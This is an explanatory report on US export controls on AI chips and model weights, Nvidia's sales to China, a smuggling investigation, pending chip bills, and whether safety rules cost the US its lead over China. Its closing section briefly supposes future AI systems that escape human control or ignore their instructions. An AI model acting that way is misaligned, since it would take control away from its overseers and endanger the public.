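Companies could apply to become validated end users. Approved companies got larger chip allowances in return for accepting American security rules. There were two kinds of approval, one for companies from the first group and one also open to companies from the middle group.

With universal approval, a company from the first group could build data centres in most of the world without applying for a licence each time. It could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the first group, and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. For example, an American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in the middle group and up to 70,000 in a single country such as India.

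Each national approval covered one company in one country, with a limit that rose every quarter until 2027. BIS set these limits to keep each company's cluster about a year behind the size the agency expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

| Limit for the middle group | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders, per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| National quota, 2025–2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
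| National quota after a government agreement | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |
| One validated company in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |
| One validated company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 320,000 |

Chips for validated companies did not count towards the national quota, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explained. A single validated company could therefore have held more than six times its country's quota by 2027, and a country could have had several such companies. In effect, the quota limited only buyers that had not accepted the security conditions.

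According to the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), those conditions required validated companies to vet their staff, report their chips to BIS twice a year, and keep their servers in windowless rooms. The companies also had to stop relying on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies. National approval also required an agreement between the company's host government and the United States, so Washington could still withhold the larger allowance.

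### The first control on model weights

The rule also contained the first American export control on AI model weights, which applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. BIS feared that a single theft would be irreversible, because thieves can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly.

Companies from the first group of countries could still store such weights in the middle group if their data centres met the security standards. BIS would normally refuse licences to send the weights to companies from anywhere else. Customers abroad could keep using the models over the internet, since the control covered only the weights.

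BIS exempted open-weight models. It knew of none above the threshold and judged that, for the time being, their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open-weight model, reasoning that no one would have reason to steal a model weaker than one they could download.

That second exemption would have let Chinese developers loosen an American control. The better their open models became, the more American closed models would have fallen outside it. V3 also showed how poorly the threshold could track ability. A common estimate for training is six operations per active parameter per token, which for V3 gives

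6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth of the computation specified by the rule's threshold, yet V3 was the base for a model that came close to OpenAI's o1. The control would have covered the largest training runs, but not every model with comparable abilities.

### Two plans for beating China

The Biden administration presented the rule as a way both to spread American technology and to keep it from China. The White House wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) quotes Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, as saying that the rule would keep the most advanced AI "out of the hands of our foreign adversaries".

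Lennart Heim, a researcher at the policy research organisation RAND, saw the rule as a way to use America's strong position in chips to raise security standards abroad. Anthropic also supported the rule, and in April 2025 asked the government to make parts of it stricter. It wanted a lower limit on the chips that could be ordered without a licence, which would make smuggling harder, and more money for enforcement. But it also wanted to let middle-group countries with good security get more chips through agreements with Washington.

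Nvidia said the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Ken Glueck, an executive at Oracle, claimed that it would shrink the world market for American chip companies by 80% and hand that market to China. He was almost certainly exaggerating, because most of the world's AI data centre capacity was in the first group, where sales could continue.

Microsoft's objection was narrower. Its president, Brad Smith, supported the security standards but wanted to drop the quotas for the middle group. He argued in February 2025 that customers there would doubt they could get enough American technology and would turn to China, as many countries had done for mobile networks. Governments also objected. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first group, and on the day of the announcement two European commissioners said the EU was an economic opportunity for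 the United States, not a security risk.

Supporters and opponents of the rule both said their policy would beat China. They disagreed largely about what middle-group countries would do if they could not buy enough American chips. Countries with no good alternative would accept the security conditions, but if China could supply them, American companies would lose customers for little gain.

In 2025 Huawei could not meet demand in China, so a country that reached its quota of American chips could not simply have switched to Huawei's Ascend chips. The risk was greater in the long term, because a limit on American sales would have given Huawei a reason to build chips for export.

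CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued instead that the rule would push countries towards open models, where China was becoming the leader. Malaysia, for example, had been on course to have the world's third-largest data centre industry by 2026, and had a lot to lose from a quota. But open models need chips too, and the rule left foreign customers free to use closed American models over the internet. The quotas were never enforced, and Chinese open models still spread very quickly after the rule was withdrawn. Withdrawing it was therefore not enough to stop them, though keeping it might have made them spread faster.

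### The withdrawal of 13 May 2025

The Trump administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries, Steptoe reported. Raimondo had described the rule's purpose in much the same way.

BIS issued three guidance documents the same day. In the first, it warned companies worldwide that using certain advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, risked breaking American law because the chips' makers had probably used American technology without permission. A Malaysian company that had never dealt with the United States could in principle be penalized for using them.

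The second document dealt with renting chips to Chinese developers. A supplier might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would use its chips to train models for a Chinese company, and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS also said it might put foreign companies that did such training on the Entity List even if they had broken no rule. The licence requirement was narrower than a general ban on renting to Chinese companies, since a supplier could often say it expected only commercial use.

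The third document listed 11 warning signs that a buyer might be diverting chips, along with checks for suppliers to make on new customers and data centres. Together, the documents addressed some of the smuggling and rental problems that had prompted the original rule, but they left much of the work of spotting violations to the companies selling the chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its officials not to enforce the rule and said it would formally repeal it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and later issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. There is no sign that BIS had published a repeal by the summer of 2026. On 21 July 2026, the Federal Register's record of the rule showed no later correction or repeal, but it linked to an entry in the government's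 list of planned regulations called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". The rule was therefore probably still formally in place, but without effect.

### Gulf deals and a programme to sell American AI

Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day of the withdrawal. Nvidia announced that it would supply 18,000 of its newest Blackwell chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Two days later, the American and UAE governments announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that could let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The rule's basic quota had allowed 50,000 H100s over three years.

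These deals still needed licences, because the 2023 controls on chips for the Gulf remained in force after the withdrawal. The Commerce Department did not clear sales to Humain and to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, until November 2025, with a limit equivalent to 35,000 Blackwell chips. That number would have exceeded a national quota under the rule, though a validated company could have bought more. The administration had kept the idea of exchanging chips for commitments, but it negotiated with each country separately instead of publishing one set of terms.

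The bargaining also covered trade. Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* described a deal in which Malaysian companies agreed to buy about $150 billion of American chips, aerospace equipment and data centre equipment over five years, and the United States reduced tariffs on Malaysian goods. Separate deals let Washington adapt its terms to each country, but made it harder for companies to predict how many chips they could buy.

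In July 2025 Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* asked groups of companies to offer foreign customers "full-stack" packages of chips, cloud services, data systems, AI models, security and applications. The government would choose which packages to promote and would help companies sell them. Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025) explained that the administration wanted allies to use American technology so that the United States could compete better with China. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* described a similar aim of making other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

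The programme took some time to set up, and the department invited proposals only from 1 April to 30 June 2026. It planned to decide on each within 60 days of receiving a complete application, according to its Federal Register notice (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, said the packages would work with local data and languages and would not lock customers into one supplier, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies*. The administration also planned to send up to 5,000 American volunteers and advisers to partner countries over five years to help people use the technology.

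The exports programme gave countries a reason to choose American AI, but it did not replace the quotas or the control on weights. On 14 July 2026 Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that he did not think the diffusion rule was "worth replacing", AsiaOne reported. He said BIS would still issue new rules on chips and AI, but did not describe them. He also defended a decision four days earlier to loosen controls on the UAE, which made it easier to sell Nvidia chips there.

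At the same hearing, members of Congress raised the problem that had led BIS to write the rule. On 31 May the Commerce Department had issued guidance on a possible loophole through which foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies may have obtained Blackwell chips. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, asked why the guidance seemed to let the subsidiaries keep the chips. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves.

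## Selling Nvidia chips to China, from the H20 ban to the 2026 defence bill

While BIS tried to stop restricted chips from reaching Chinese companies through foreign subsidiaries, the Trump administration was deciding which chips Nvidia could sell to China openly. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and agreed in December to allow sales of the much faster H200. Few of the newly permitted chips reached China, largely because the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying them.

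### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chips to China, because they might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers and could not easily sell it elsewhere. The company took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and orders already placed with suppliers.

The ban lasted about three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, and on 14 July the company said the government had promised to grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the change to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales in China. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal,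 because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

By then Beijing had begun to resist. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained hidden ways of tracking it or shutting it down. Nvidia denied that it did. In August officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the ban began.

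### The GAIN AI Act and the H200 decision

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their AI chips to American companies before selling them to China. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Nvidia lobbied against the act with the White House's support, and negotiators dropped it from the final bill. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Banks later accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

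On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20, which does arithmetic less than a sixth as fast.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into a rule on 13 January 2026. Until then it had normally refused licences for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. It would now judge applications case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) lists the main terms. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export, and the number shipped to China could not exceed 50% of the number sold to American customers.

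The testing requirement also gave the government a way to collect its 25%. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so chips sent to an American laboratory became imports, and the government could charge a tariff on them without taxing exports.

### The dependence and denial arguments

Supporters of the sales wanted China to keep depending on American chips. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, argued that a complete ban would hand Huawei the entire Chinese market. If Chinese programmers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, they will probably want Nvidia's next ones too, which would leave Huawei with fewer customers to pay for its research and help it find faults in its chips. Nvidia could also spend its profits from China on developing better chips.

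Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States benefited most when other countries built their AI on American technology. He also said that Americans should always get the most advanced chips first. At the hearing, Banks pointed out that the GAIN AI Act, which Huang had called "detrimental" to the country a year earlier, was meant to ensure this. Huang said he did not remember the comment and did not know the details of the bill.

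In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalled voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American rules. The comparison supports the long-term worry about Huawei, but it is weaker for the next few years because Huawei has struggled to make enough chips even for China.

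Opponents of the sales argued that China is short of computing power and the United States should not relieve the shortage. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress that H200s would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization". Esposito and Sergi wrote that he expected the chips to help with nuclear weapons design, cyber warfare, autonomous drones and surveillance. John Moolenaar had made a similar case against the H20, stressing that it was better than anything Huawei could produce.

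At the hearing where Huang testified, Warren said she had never met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Huang did not want that either, but they disagreed over how much a refusal to sell would weaken the Chinese military. An army can do a lot with a few thousand chips, which it might obtain despite a ban, whereas a company training and running frontier models for millions of customers needs far more. Refusing to sell is therefore a better way to slow China's AI companies than to keep chips from its armed forces.

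Both arguments also depend on how Beijing responds. If Beijing pushes Chinese companies towards Huawei only when they cannot buy from Nvidia, sales could slow Huawei down. If it is determined to replace Nvidia anyway, sales give China more computing power in the meantime but the United States little lasting influence.

### Chips approved and chips delivered

Chinese customs officials told shipping agents in mid-January 2026 that H200s could not enter the country. Later that month Beijing agreed to import several hundred thousand, according to a Reuters report cited in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. But by April Beijing had reportedly indicated that it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances.

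Meanwhile, by mid-May the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s per licence. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that Beijing had told its technology companies to wait, and that Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing that month partly to break the deadlock.

By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The New York Times found that the department had approved about two dozen companies as buyers or server assemblers,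 some with ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of the Chinese military.

| Stage | Number of chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by Chinese companies | reportedly over 2 million H200s | for delivery in 2026 |
| Accepted by Beijing | several hundred thousand H200s | January 2026 |
| Approved by Washington | nearly 880,000 H200s and similar chips | by 11 May 2026 |
| Delivered | none | by mid-May 2026 |

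Exports were still minimal in July, and on 17 November Nvidia said it was not shipping H200s to China. Eastland reported that Nvidia had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the quarter to October. Even if all of that had come from H200s, at an assumed $25,000 each, it would have bought about 96,000 chips, roughly a ninth of the number approved by May. Nvidia told investors to expect no revenue from China.

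This record is hard to reconcile with the dependence argument, because Beijing kept out most of the chips that Washington offered. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China seemed to be rejecting the H200 because it wanted to be independent in chips. Lutnick's remark about addiction probably helped those in Beijing who thought that buying American chips was a trap.

Huawei's AI chip shipments in China also grew, reaching 572,000 in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall, which blamed the Biden administration's controls. Those controls probably strengthened China's desire for its own chips, but Huawei's shipments grew even while Washington was approving H200 sales on a large scale.

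A supporter of the sales could reply that Chinese companies wanted the H200, as their orders show, and that a steady supply from 2023 onwards might have kept Huawei smaller. That is possible, but Beijing's behaviour in 2026 suggests that it wanted to import just enough chips to cover what Huawei could not supply and keep the rest of the market for Huawei. Under such a policy, American sales would ease China's shortage without making it much more dependent on American chips.

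The argument for denying China the chips has not had a clear test either. So few H200s were delivered that no one knows how much 880,000 of them would have helped Chinese developers or the Chinese military. The orders suggest that the chips would have been valuable, as Pottinger claimed. But refusing to sell chips directly achieves much less if Chinese companies can rent them abroad or buy smuggled ones, and in 2026 they were doing both.

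### DeepSeek and the Entity List

The administration also delayed putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, even as American officials made increasingly serious accusations against the company. The Korea Times reported in *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* that members of Congress criticised Lutnick over the government's refusal to add dozens of Chinese companies to the list. The administration was in trade talks with Beijing for much of this period, which may explain its caution.

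Listing DeepSeek would have had a limited effect, because Nvidia already could not sell Blackwell chips to any Chinese company. It would mainly have made it harder for DeepSeek to get a licence for H200s, and it would also have covered other American goods and software. It would not have stopped Americans from using the models DeepSeek had already published.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The case that most changed the mood in Congress involved Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. Megaspeed had bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips, and Alibaba was among its customers and backers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang*. American officials suspect that Megaspeed helped Chinese companies obtain restricted chips. The Justice Department was still investigating in early December 2026.

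Nvidia had its own doubts about Megaspeed in 2025. It tried to inspect chips it had shipped to the company, many of which sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them. Huang told senators that "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a list of companies Nvidia would not sell to.

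Teter did this in June 2025, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Five months later, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Warren accused him of lying. Huang said the statement was truthful because Nvidia's investigations had not led it to believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips. He also said he could not remember when he learned of the sales ban. The blocked inspections limited what Nvidia could know, but they do not prove that Megaspeed diverted anything.

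Huang conceded at the hearing, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He blamed a long chain of resellers, and said Nvidia had never knowingly sold to a smuggler and had still found no proof against Megaspeed.

The Commerce Department's role is also in dispute. Lau and colleagues wrote that its agents had been investigating Megaspeed for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions. On 23 November 2026 the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List. BIS can list a company on suspicion, so the listing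 was not a finding of guilt.

### Huang's resignation and return

On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. On 8 November he acknowledged an affair. China's foreign ministry called the spying claim "groundless speculation", and Singapore said it had investigated her, but not for espionage. The US attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. According to CNN, the available intelligence did not establish that she was a spy.

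In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which halted sales. The Trump administration reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. That month, Congress left the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to give American buyers priority over buyers in China, out of the final defence bill for fiscal year 2026.

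Nvidia said that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made the board confident that Jensen Huang's return posed no security risk, according to WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid that stumbled*. Trump claimed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, according to Mint's *Nvidia Board decided to reinstate Jensen Huang on Sunday, management was informed*. But the board reinstated him while its own investigation was still under way.

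Huang testified under oath that he had never given Alice Huang sensitive information and had not believed she was a spy. He confirmed donating $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, said Huang's relationship with the president had compromised national security. No public evidence links the donation to the H200 decision. But Trump had helped restore the head of a company that his Commerce Department regulates, and many in Congress no longer wanted to leave chip sales to the administration.

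### The rule on renting chips abroad

On 16 November 2026, while Huang was out of office, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access to address the gap that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where this was reportedly happening. Some Chinese companies had hurried to rent more capacity abroad, fearing that the Huang affair would lead to new restrictions.

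Eastland described the rule as a first step towards keeping Chinese companies from using clusters large enough to train advanced models. Enforcement depends on data centres finding out who their customers are, and a Chinese developer might rent through a company registered elsewhere. A later administration could also repeal the rule without Congress's approval.

### Three chip bills in the defence bill

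Sponsors of stricter controls again turned to the NDAA, because Congress has passed one every year for about half a century. The Senate's version already contained three chip bills before the scandal (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat expected to succeed him in January, then supported including chip restrictions in the final bill. The administration had given technical advice but had not endorsed the three measures.

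The AI Overwatch Act would put limits on chip sales to China into law. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the original version. His bill would have given each chamber of Congress 30 days to review and potentially block a licence, as Congress can with arms sales, and required BIS to refuse licences for any chip better than the H200. It would also have blocked sales of new chips that came close to the limits, so that Nvidia could not design another chip like the H20.

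Sacks backed criticism that the bill attacked Trump's authority. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) quoted the activist Laura Loomer, who warned that a Democratic House under Jeffries might use its new powers to approve sales to China. After the Democrats won the House in November, Jeffries instead pressed for tighter limits.

Senator Jim Banks put a revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill in July. Before approving sales of less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that they would not reduce American supply or allow unauthorised remote access, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The White House later added provisions against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres. If these provisions remain in the final text, they would give the remote-access restrictions a firmer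 basis than a Commerce Department rule would.

The Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling, would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called the technology untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, however, Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are. Such software works only on machines that are switched on and connected, so it would have been little help with Megaspeed's unopened boxes.

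The Match Act covers the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then apply American controls to companies there. It would affect ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, which expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. An earlier draft would have banned such companies from servicing restricted machines already in Chinese factories, but negotiators softened it to allow servicing with American permission. The machines need regular maintenance, and a factory that cannot get it may eventually have to stop using them.

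Eastland reported that on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang, Scott gave the last approval needed to include the three bills. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. The committee had authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Accounts differ on how long the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips. Banks's July version set the ban at 18 months, and Eastland reported "at least 18 months" for the version leaders had just approved. Lau and colleagues, writing three days earlier about revised drafts, said the ban would be permanent, but they may have been describing a different draft.

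If the bill became law in December 2026, an 18-month ban would end around June 2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office. He has said he does not want China to have Blackwell chips. But he approved the H200 once Nvidia was selling a newer generation, and Blackwell already has a successor. Lifting a permanent ban would take another act of Congress.

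## The argument that safety rules would let China win

The chip bills before Congress would slow China down, while defenders of the China argument say the government should not slow American developers down with safety rules. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". On the day Nvidia's shares fell, David Sacks wrote that President Biden's order on AI safety had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

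Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, quotes these statements and many like them in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He asks whether dropping safety rules would make a country more secure even if it really is in a race.

### What has to be true

The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. China is trying to build the same capability.
2. Whoever builds it first gains a lasting advantage.
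3. Safety rules slow the leading country appreciably.
4. The speed gained by dropping the rules is worth more than the risk they would have removed.

If all four claims are true, the argument is strong. A country that came second in a decisive technology could not go back and win, but the winner could still write safety rules afterwards. Abiri sums up this plan as "win first, tidy up later". Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* quotes Marc Andreessen, who wanted the United States to win so that "our way of life is not displaced by the much darker Chinese vision".

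Abiri grants the first premise and tests the other three. But in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They also warn that an American sprint based on this premise could provoke China to race, which would help make the premise true.

### How long a lead lasts

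Abiri's main evidence against a lasting lead is test scores. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion of private AI investment, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

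He gives several reasons why money and chips did not produce a longer lead. The cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in two years. Developers openly released about two-thirds of the large general-purpose models that came out in 2023. Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change employers, and 47% of the top researchers in 2022 had studied in China as undergraduates.

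The scores exaggerate how far the gap closed, because the best models were already close to full marks on MMLU, so two models could differ little in score even if one was much better. Later estimates still put Chinese models several months behind. A Chinese developer can therefore match a particular American model within months, but by then the Americans usually have a better one, so the United States can stay ahead for years.

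The value of a few months' lead depends on what a country can do with it. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that if Thomas Edison won the electricity race, his victory didn't make Menlo Park "a second Rome". Edison got rich, the balance of power stayed the same, and every developed country now has electricity. The comparison works if AI is about as important as electricity. Most people who expect a decisive victory think AI will be different because it can speed up its own development.

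### What actual rules cost

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California Sets Standards for AI Transparency* (2025), developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, and a violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. Large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis.

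The leading companies were already doing much of this work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a developer meets the reporting duty if it already puts the required information in its system card, the document that companies usually publish with a new model. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 and copied California's main requirements, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), so a company can use most of the same work in both states. New York will begin enforcement in January 2027.

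The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, has tried to estimate the cost. A critic of the RAISE Act asked several chatbots to read it and estimate the work for one frontier developer. Their answers, in AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. With a working year of 2,000 hours, that is between half a job and one and a half. Even at an assumed $300 an hour, the highest estimate comes to

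2,810 × $300 = $843,000

which is less than 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue at which California's extra duties begin.

Chatbots' guesses are poor evidence, and these seem to be about the law before New York amended it. They are still useful because they come from an opponent, who had no reason to make the burden look small. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* used the same method to argue that officials underestimate such costs. The official estimate for BIS's proposed reporting rule was 333 hours, and three chatbots gave 280, 380 and 1,140. One chatbot's estimate was therefore below the official figure, and even the highest was only about half a year's work for one person.

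Alexander reached a similar conclusion about larger safety programmes in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, calling their effect on the race "so small that even the sign is uncertain". Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises his estimate that safety rules add at most 1–2% to the cost of training. If an American developer with a fixed budget could buy ten times as much computing power as its Chinese rival, a 2% increase in cost would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times.

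In a race, though, time matters more than money. Writing a safety report does not hold up a training run. Waiting for an official's permission can delay a release for months, but neither state law requires such permission, and a developer can publish its report on the day it releases the model.

One of Abiri's clearest examples of a long delay comes from China, where Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment. When Sacks asked whether China would restrain its companies and answered "Obviously not", the country had already had binding rules on generative AI for more than a year.

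Abiri also makes the bolder claim that well-designed rules speed up innovation, but his evidence is weak. Financial companies in a British scheme for supervised trials got to market 40% faster than under the regulator's usual process, but that compares two kinds of regulation. American drug reviews became much quicker after Congress reformed them, but the median review still took almost ten months, longer than most estimates of the American lead in AI. A survey he cites as early evidence from AI regulation asked investors about digital assets. The studies he cites on environmental rules are more relevant, since they found that strict standards often led companies to innovate. But a carmaker has years to design a cleaner car, while an AI developer may lose its lead in months.

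Abiri accepts that bad rules can do harm. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, an American banking law that raised the industry's costs by over $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. The evidence on AI laws supports a more modest conclusion than his. The rules now in force in America cost large developers very little, but that doesn't show that a licensing system would also cost them little.

### Two weeks or six months

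The effect of a safety rule on the American lead depends on how long a delay it causes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best American developer is four months ahead of the best Chinese one, and a rule delays the American developer once while the Chinese developer keeps its pace. A two-week delay would cut the lead to about three and a half months, while a six-month delay would put the American developer two months behind.

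If every new model required a two-week halt in all research, the delays would add up to the whole lead after nine models. They would add up to much less if engineers could work on the next model during the tests.

The illustration also assumes that the Chinese developer's progress doesn't depend on the American developer's. To the extent that the Chinese developer learns from American models, by distillation or by reading published research, an American delay slows it too. If each month of American delay slowed the Chinese developer by half a month, the six-month delay would shorten the American lead by three months, to one month.

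The China argument is a reasonable objection to a rule that stops development for six months, but a far weaker one to a two-week test or a report that takes one employee a year to write. Politicians often use it against all three. Sam Altman drew the distinction in May 2025, when he asked the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

### Who bears the risk of going faster

The fourth premise compares the danger of losing the race with the dangers of running it. Abiri sorts the dangers of running it by when they might arrive. Cheaply made fakes and automated hacking are already here, and in May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly lowered share prices. Within a few years, AI may help more people make biological weapons. Later systems might escape human control.

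Many of these harms would fall on the racing country itself. Americans are likely to be among the first users of a new American model, so they would be among the first to suffer if it helped criminals or ignored its instructions. An engineered disease or an uncontrolled superintelligence would not stay within one country's borders, so it could harm the United States even if the United States won the race.

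Rendall and colleagues also warn of war. Governments can count missiles, but they cannot reliably measure a rival's AI, so both sides might enter a conflict expecting to win. A government that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage could also be quick to attack in a crisis. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. But a government that wrongly feared losing its nuclear forces might still strike first.

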